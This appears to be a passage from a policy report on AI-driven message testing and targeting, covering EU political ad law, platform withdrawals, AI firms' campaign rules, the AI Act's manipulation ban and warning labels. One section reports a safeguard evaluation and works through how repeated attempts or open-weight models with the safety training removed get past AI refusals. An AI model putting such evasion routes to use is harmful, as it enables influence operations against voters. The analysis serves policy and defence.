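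In the influence cases, false identities gave the operators away. The Argentine campaign had a Facebook page called El Horizonte, which claimed an editorial address in Argentina while its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A page called Kenya Watchtower was originally called Farmtown5. Neither fact is conclusive on its own, since real publishers hire foreign contractors and change their names. In fraud cases, complaints and victims' attempts to reverse payments can also help identify operators. Checks like these provide the kind of second test needed in the base-rate example, because honest companies that run hundreds of variants seldom also invent staff or have many customers asking for their money back.

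Senders who use their own names and say nothing false are the hardest to catch. An ad library may be enough to expose a party that makes two different tax promises to different voters. It would not expose a gambling company that times its free bets to follow heavy losses, because the ads themselves would look innocent. An investigator would have to match the time of each offer to the customer's losses, and only the company has both records.

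## Laws and platform rules that limit testing and targeting

Regulators who can't tell honest testers from manipulative ones can still make testing less useful to both. They can restrict personal data, the writing of variants, delivery or feedback, or they can warn recipients. The European Union has gone furthest with such rules, and two of the largest advertising platforms responded by refusing all political ads there.

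### Personal data

The EU's political advertising rules have applied in full since October 10, 2025. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a sender may use personal data to decide who sees an online political ad only if three conditions hold:

- Whoever controls the data collected them from the person directly, instead of buying or borrowing them.
- The person has given explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
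- Nobody uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, to build a profile of the person. Consent does not lift this condition.

The conditions also cover the platform's own delivery software. An advertiser who selects no audience would still need people's consent if the platform used their data to predict who would respond. People who refuse must be able to use an equivalent service without political ads. A sender may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age.

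These rules remove much of the data that political matching relies on, since party support is a political opinion and Tappin and colleagues' targeting needed only one such trait. Senders can still run random tests, because they do not need personal data to choose recipients if they assign variants by chance and then show everyone the winner.

Party newsletters are exempt if they go only to members, former members or subscribers and the party doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message. The Obama campaign, which wrote to 166 segments in one day, would have lost this exemption. A party that splits its list at random would probably keep the exemption until it used a subscriber's past responses to choose that person's next email.

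Each targeted political ad must come with a notice that lists the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the reasons for choosing them, the number of people reached and the role of AI in targeting or delivery. The sender must also keep records of its targeting methods and publish a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights. National data protection authorities enforce these duties and the limits on targeting.

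The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, sets a narrower limit that also covers commercial ads. A platform may not show people ads based on profiles that use sensitive data, or show profile-based ads to users it knows are children. But debt, unemployment and gambling losses don't legally count as sensitive data, so the rule doesn't stop a platform from showing loan offers to people who are short of money. The rule also doesn't apply when a company emails its own customers.

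The United States has no comparable federal limit on political targeting. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Cambridge Analytica concerned how the firm obtained its data, and the firm could lawfully have targeted the same voters with honestly obtained data. Congress has considered bills on AI in elections, but they deal with other problems. One proposed law that OpenAI supports, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would forbid knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. It would not affect a campaign that matches true messages to voters.

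### What happened when Meta and Google left

Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on October 6, 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta calls the requirements unworkable and legally uncertain, and argues that people will see less relevant content as a result. Politicians can still post on its platforms without paying. Google also left the EU political ad market.

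In a commentary, the German journalist Ingo Dachwitz argues that the companies could have followed the new rules and that their decision was calculated (Dachwitz, 2026, *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*). Both explanations may be partly right. The regulation requires separate consent from users, while Meta's advertising business depends on using data about everyone to predict responses. An ad system that ignored those data would be lawful but less profitable, and political ads may not bring in enough money to justify building it.

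The withdrawal did not affect all parties equally. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that German parties and other political groups spent around €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, or about €385,000. The Greens spent around ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. Before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, every party's digital ad spending was effectively zero, so the AfD's rivals had lost a tool that the AfD had hardly used. Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped shape the result, though it did not decide it.

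Even that is doubtful, because so little money was involved. If winning a vote costs €200 in advertising, about the American figure in Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, the Greens' €3.9 million would have won some 19,000 votes in an election in which about 50 million people voted. State elections have fewer voters but also less spending. Losing these ads may have mattered more for reminding supporters to vote or finding volunteers, which the figures on persuasion don't cover.

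Unpaid posts replaced the ads. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the campaigns in eastern Germany seem to have become more varied without ads, but that the platforms' feed algorithms now matter more and reward populism. Like an ad system, a feed algorithm learns from people's responses and shows them more of what they react to. The law has therefore pushed parties from one adaptive system to another that leaves no public record of who paid for what.

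The platforms have also enforced their own bans poorly. According to Who Targets Me, a few hundred ads that mentioned German parties got through in the months before the Saxony-Anhalt election, though few came from official campaigns and they reached few people. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic enforcement failures during Hungary's election in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians in Ireland were still running ads on Meta in September 2026. Meta rejected such ads when somebody pointed them out.

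The European Commission is looking for ways to make the rules easier to follow. It invited interested groups to a meeting on November 4, 2026 to review early experience with the rules and make them legally clearer (*Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026). Who Targets Me argues that the EU should have limited the law to transparency and verifying advertisers, and that the platforms would then probably have kept carrying political ads there.

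### What AI companies let campaigns write

AI companies also have rules on political messages, and OpenAI's are stricter than any of the laws above. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar everyone, not just official campaigns, from using its models for mass messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may not create individualized or segmented campaign messages, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. They also may not use the models to decide which voters get which messages, or to run a campaign chatbot for the public. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

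The rules cover writing and choosing but allow much of the analysis. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to summarize survey results, study trends in its data and suggest themes for a speech. It could ask ChatGPT which arguments did best in its last test, then have another company's model write the emails. The rules don't cover businesses that test ads for shoes or loans.

Anthropic used to ban all campaign content, but according to its *Usage policy update*, the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company now forbids deceptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign may therefore ask Claude to write one email to all its supporters, but not versions aimed at individual voters. OpenAI, by contrast, does not allow its models to create campaign emails or texts.

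Anthropic's rule fits the evidence on harm better than OpenAI's because it separates honest writing from targeting and deceit. OpenAI's rule stops even a volunteer who wants help with a leaflet for a whole town. But Anthropic's rule is harder to enforce, because a request for a cheerful email to young parents looks the same whether the campaign will send it to a broad group or to 200 people picked from a database.

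Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how well its models kept to the rules when given 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that copied the methods of influence operations, the figures were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

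But a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, or 46% if the chance were 6%. These figures are only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and Anthropic may detect them and close the account first, but they show why a high score on single conversations is not enough.

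The company also tested whether models could run an influence campaign from start to finish without human help. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. The protection therefore comes mostly from training and monitoring, since the models are able to do much of the work. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove the safety training and avoid the monitoring.

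In January 2024, a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model after OpenAI barred the developer of its chatbot, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The start-up Delphi had built the chatbot, Dean.Bot, to imitate Phillips. The texting bots of the 2026 midterms are further evidence that a ban by one large company does not keep an industry from forming.

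The rules on fraud and impersonation have similar limits. The Cambodian networks that used ChatGPT for romance scams broke OpenAI's rules from their first message, but the company could act only once it had found them. The rules still have some value, because fraudsters who choose the most capable or convenient models expose their prompts to investigators.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold, with a plausible causal link between them. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

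The lender in the previous section is a good test case. Its software learned to send a line about eviction to people who had just missed a rent payment.

*Use of an AI system.* The ban covers both sellers and users of an AI system. A lender would meet this condition if an AI model wrote its message variants and its software learned whom to send them to. A lender that used a spreadsheet to compare two letters written by people would not, even if it found the same line about eviction.

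The Commission counts techniques that exploit a person's circumstances as subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and gives tailored messages based on personal data as an example. The fact that nobody told the lender's software to look for frightened people is no defence in itself, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulation from their training or rewards. A company can escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. Accurate text is not a full defence either, since the guidelines cite a European court ruling that accurate information can mislead through its presentation.

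*A seriously distorted decision.* The message must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed choice and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The lender's own tests could prove the second part. Suppose the lender assigned messages at random to people who had missed a payment, and 3% took the loan after the ordinary message and 5% after the one about eviction. The difference would show that the line about eviction changed some people's decisions, but not whether they panicked or learned that the loan could save their home. To establish that their ability to choose was impaired, an investigator would have to look at whether borrowers understood the interest rate and their other options.

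Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it must have happened or be likely to happen. A loan at a ruinous rate could qualify, while a cheap loan that lets people keep their homes probably would not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists severity, scale, duration and the vulnerability of those affected among the factors to consider. It also gives political profiling as an example of something that could significantly affect citizens without causing the significant harm the ban requires.

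The required causal link is the easiest part to prove if the company has run randomized tests. Good records of those tests are therefore evidence against the company, but investigators first have to know enough to ask for them.

Applied to other campaigns, the conditions give these results:

| Condition | Lender who mentions eviction to people behind on rent | Party that uses AI to promise two groups opposite tax changes | Shoe shop whose software finds the best photo |
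|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Probably | No |
| Seriously distorted decision | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Significant harm | Only if the loan is bad for the borrower | Hard to prove | No |

A second ban covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One example of this, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, is software that aims predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes, which is close to the lender's case. The ban also requires a distorted decision and significant harm. It fits the gambler who gets a free bet after heavy losses less well, because having just lost money is not obviously a social or economic situation. The first ban might still apply to that case.

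The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Open and accurate appeals to emotion remain lawful. The bans therefore don't apply to much of message testing, including nearly all political persuasion, but a broader ban would let officials punish ordinary campaigning.

Enforcement is another weak point. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found in July that most member states were behind schedule in naming authorities to enforce the Act. The European Union amended the Act that month, but kept the ban on manipulation unchanged. The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms, so any case against Meta's ad software under the Act would go to the AI Office, while the lender would answer to a national authority. The Commission's current case against Meta over scam ads relies on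 the Digital Services Act, which does not require the Commission to prove that the software manipulated anyone.

### Delivery and feedback

Several forms of sender verification already exist. Since 2018, Meta has required political advertisers to prove who they are. American mobile carriers require organizations to register before sending bulk texts from ordinary phone numbers. Federal rules add little, because a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the consent rule for automatic texting to equipment that generates numbers at random or in sequence, and campaigns get their phone numbers from voter lists.

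Verifying advertisers' identities works against fraud only if the platform bans fraudsters quickly. Suppose a verified identity costs a fraudster $1,000 to rent or steal, and each victim brings in $600. If the platform bans the account after one victim, the fraudster loses $400. If the ban comes after ten victims, the fraudster makes $5,000, enough for five more identities. An honest advertiser proves its identity only once, so verification with quick bans is one of the few measures that cost abusers much more than honest advertisers.

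A cap on the number of variants is only a proposal, and it would limit campaigns less than it seems to. A campaign with 100,000 people to test on gets its best result from about nine variants, according to the formula in the section on choosing messages, so a cap of ten would not affect it. With ten million people, the best number is well over 100, and the same cap would reduce the gain from testing by about a third, from 0.67 to 0.46 percentage points. The cap would therefore mainly restrict the largest senders, who could get around it by spreading their variants over several accounts. In a chatbot conversation, every reply is new, so there would be no clear way to count variants.

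A minimum audience size would stop a sender from aiming a message at 50 named people. In 2019, Google adopted a related rule that restricted election advertisers to targeting by age, gender, postcode and the content of the page. Such limits apply to the advertiser, but the platform's software can still pick individuals within a large audience. Advertisers can also still target by the traits that matter most if those traits are permitted, and Tappin and colleagues found no benefit from combining several traits.

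Platforms could instead make the response data less exact. Suppose a platform adds a random error of about 20 clicks to every count it gives an advertiser. A variant with a million views and a 2% click rate has about 20,000 clicks, so the error hardly matters. The same variant shown to 500 people in a narrow group has about ten clicks, so the error makes the count useless. The advertiser could still find the best message for the audience as a whole but would struggle to learn what works on small groups. The platform would have to stop advertisers from requesting the same count many times, because averaging the answers would remove the error.

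Delaying feedback would slow bandit algorithms that change each variant's share of the audience every hour. Apple has already made email opens a less reliable signal in order to protect privacy. Since 2021 its Mail app has been able to load images in advance, so an email can count as opened when nobody has read it. Senders responded by relying more on clicks and purchases, and most restrictions like this would probably lead to a similar shift. A fraudster can give each variant its own link or phone number and count the payments, without using the platform's figures. If only the advertiser's data are blurred, the platform can still use the exact data to do the optimizing itself.

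Ad libraries make testing visible without restricting it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep a library of all their ads that shows the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The EU is also building a repository for online political ads, which opened for voluntary use on October 12, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), each entry will give the sponsor, the amount spent, the source of the money and the wider campaign. But Meta and Google, where most such ads would have appeared, no longer carry them in the EU.

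A more complete archive would link all variants of a campaign and show how each performed with each group. A researcher could then see that the line about eviction had gone mainly to people in debt, and that the software had chosen it because they responded to it. No EU archive currently has to publish responses, and publishing them would let competitors copy the most effective messages without running their own tests. Giving the results only to regulators or approved researchers would avoid most of that problem.

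### Labels and warnings

Disclosure rules are meant to inform the recipient. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that offer chatbots must design them to tell people they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must say so. AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry a marking that software can read. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add it, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so all these duties now apply.

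A person who gets an AI-written email about shoes will usually see no label, because the required marking is machine-readable and the duty to label text visibly covers only certain publications on matters of public interest. The Act also requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people they use it on. That would rule out a commercial version of the virtual reality experiment in which participants learned only later that the chatbot had their heart rate. Since 2019, a California law has prohibited using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell goods or influence a vote.

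Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them. People who see such a label learn that the speaker is an AI, but not what its goal is.

A warning about motives worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked to a chatbot. The text explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may stress one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued against the participant's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

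In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, though this could be due to chance. A third group also learned which side the chatbot would take, and their shift was 3.5 points smaller than the control group's, so the extra information made no clear difference.

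Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 60%). That figure is less certain than it looks, because when they combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only a quarter (2.1 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points without a warning). The two calculations weight the topics differently, and neither is clearly right.

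The 8.4 points may also overstate how much the chatbot persuaded people. People who start with an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the second time, even if nothing persuades them in between, and the chatbot usually argued against extreme opinions. If some of the 8.4 points came from this tendency, the warning removed a larger share of the real effect. The tendency does not bias the reduction in points, because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

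The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. But the experiments did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or only became harder to persuade. If a chatbot is giving accurate advice about vaccines, a warning that makes people discount everything it says is harmful. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and people who see the same text every day may stop noticing it. Carrella and colleagues' pop-up warnings about targeted ads did not remove the ads' advantage.

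A warning that only weakens a chatbot's effect could still make persuasion much more expensive. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot that finds its users through Meta ads costs $74 per persuaded voter. A warning that halved the effect would raise the cost to $148, and one that cut the effect by a quarter would raise it to about $99. But senders have no reason to show a warning voluntarily, so a law or a platform would have to require it, and fraudsters would still leave it out.

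### The case against strict limits

Some of these rules hurt small campaigns most. If a platform could not use location data, a council candidate whose 10,000 voters live in a region of a million people would have to pay for 100 views to reach each voter. A national party would lose little, since nearly everyone who sees its ads can vote. OpenAI's ban on writing campaign messages also affects a campaign with two volunteers more than a party that can afford 20 writers.

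Testing favoured the richer campaign in Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, so restricting it could reduce the advantage of money. Restricting all targeting could increase that advantage, so a law that treats testing and targeting as one problem may both help and harm smaller campaigns.

Health organizations depend on both testing and targeting. A diabetes charity cannot use a platform's health profiles to reach people with diabetes in the EU, although it can advertise next to articles about the disease. Testing helps health agencies find wording that people understand, as in the experiments with COVID appeals. Meta's withdrawal covered ads about social issues as well as elections, so it affected charities that don't promote candidates.

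The most general objection to limits on testing and targeting is that they restrict free expression. Campaigns routinely choose different true arguments for farmers and commuters, and a rule against this would restrict speech that no one would object to at a public meeting. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, and a government could use that power against its critics. This is a strong reason to prefer rules on identity, records and deception to limits on the number or variety of messages. The objection is weaker against limits on sensitive data, because they leave people free to say anything to everyone.

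Open-weight models weaken every rule that depends on an AI company's cooperation. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with Llama suggest that even a small open-weight model can be persuasive enough. But a sender still has to reach people through a platform, a mobile network or an email provider, so rules on delivering messages are harder to avoid than rules on writing them.

The table sums up who could enforce each measure and how a sender could most easily get around it.

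| Measure | Part affected | Who can enforce it | Evidence | Easiest way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and ban on sensitive profiles for political ads (in force in the EU) | Personal data, choosing | Data protection authorities | Removes traits that improved targeting in one of two issue tests; Meta and Google left | Parties turn to unpaid posts |
| Ban on ads based on sensitive profiles (in force in the EU) | Personal data | European Commission, national regulators | No direct test of its effect on persuasion | Debt and job loss are not sensitive data |
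| AI companies' campaign rules (in force) | Writing, choosing | The companies | 90% to 94% appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | Open-weight models |
| Ban on harmful manipulation (in force in the EU) | Writing, choosing | AI Office, national authorities | Legal analysis only | Significant harm is hard to prove |
| Sender verification (exists for some ads and texts) | Delivery | Platforms, mobile carriers | Arithmetic: works if bans are fast | Rented or stolen identities |
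| Cap on variants (proposed) | Testing | Platforms | Arithmetic: little effect on small senders | Several accounts |
| Minimum audience (partly exists) | Choosing | Platforms | Combining traits added nothing in one study | The platform picks individuals itself |
| Coarser or delayed responses (mostly proposed) | Measuring | Platforms, email apps | Arithmetic: hides small groups first | Separate links; counting payments |
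| Public ad archives (exist without response data) | Delivery | European Commission, national regulators | Can expose contradictory promises | Emails, texts and private chats |
| AI labels (in force in the EU) | Recipient | AI Office, national authorities | No loss of persuasion in one experiment | People ignore them |
| Warnings about motives (proposed) | Recipient | Platforms, AI companies | A quarter to a half less opinion change | The sender leaves them out |
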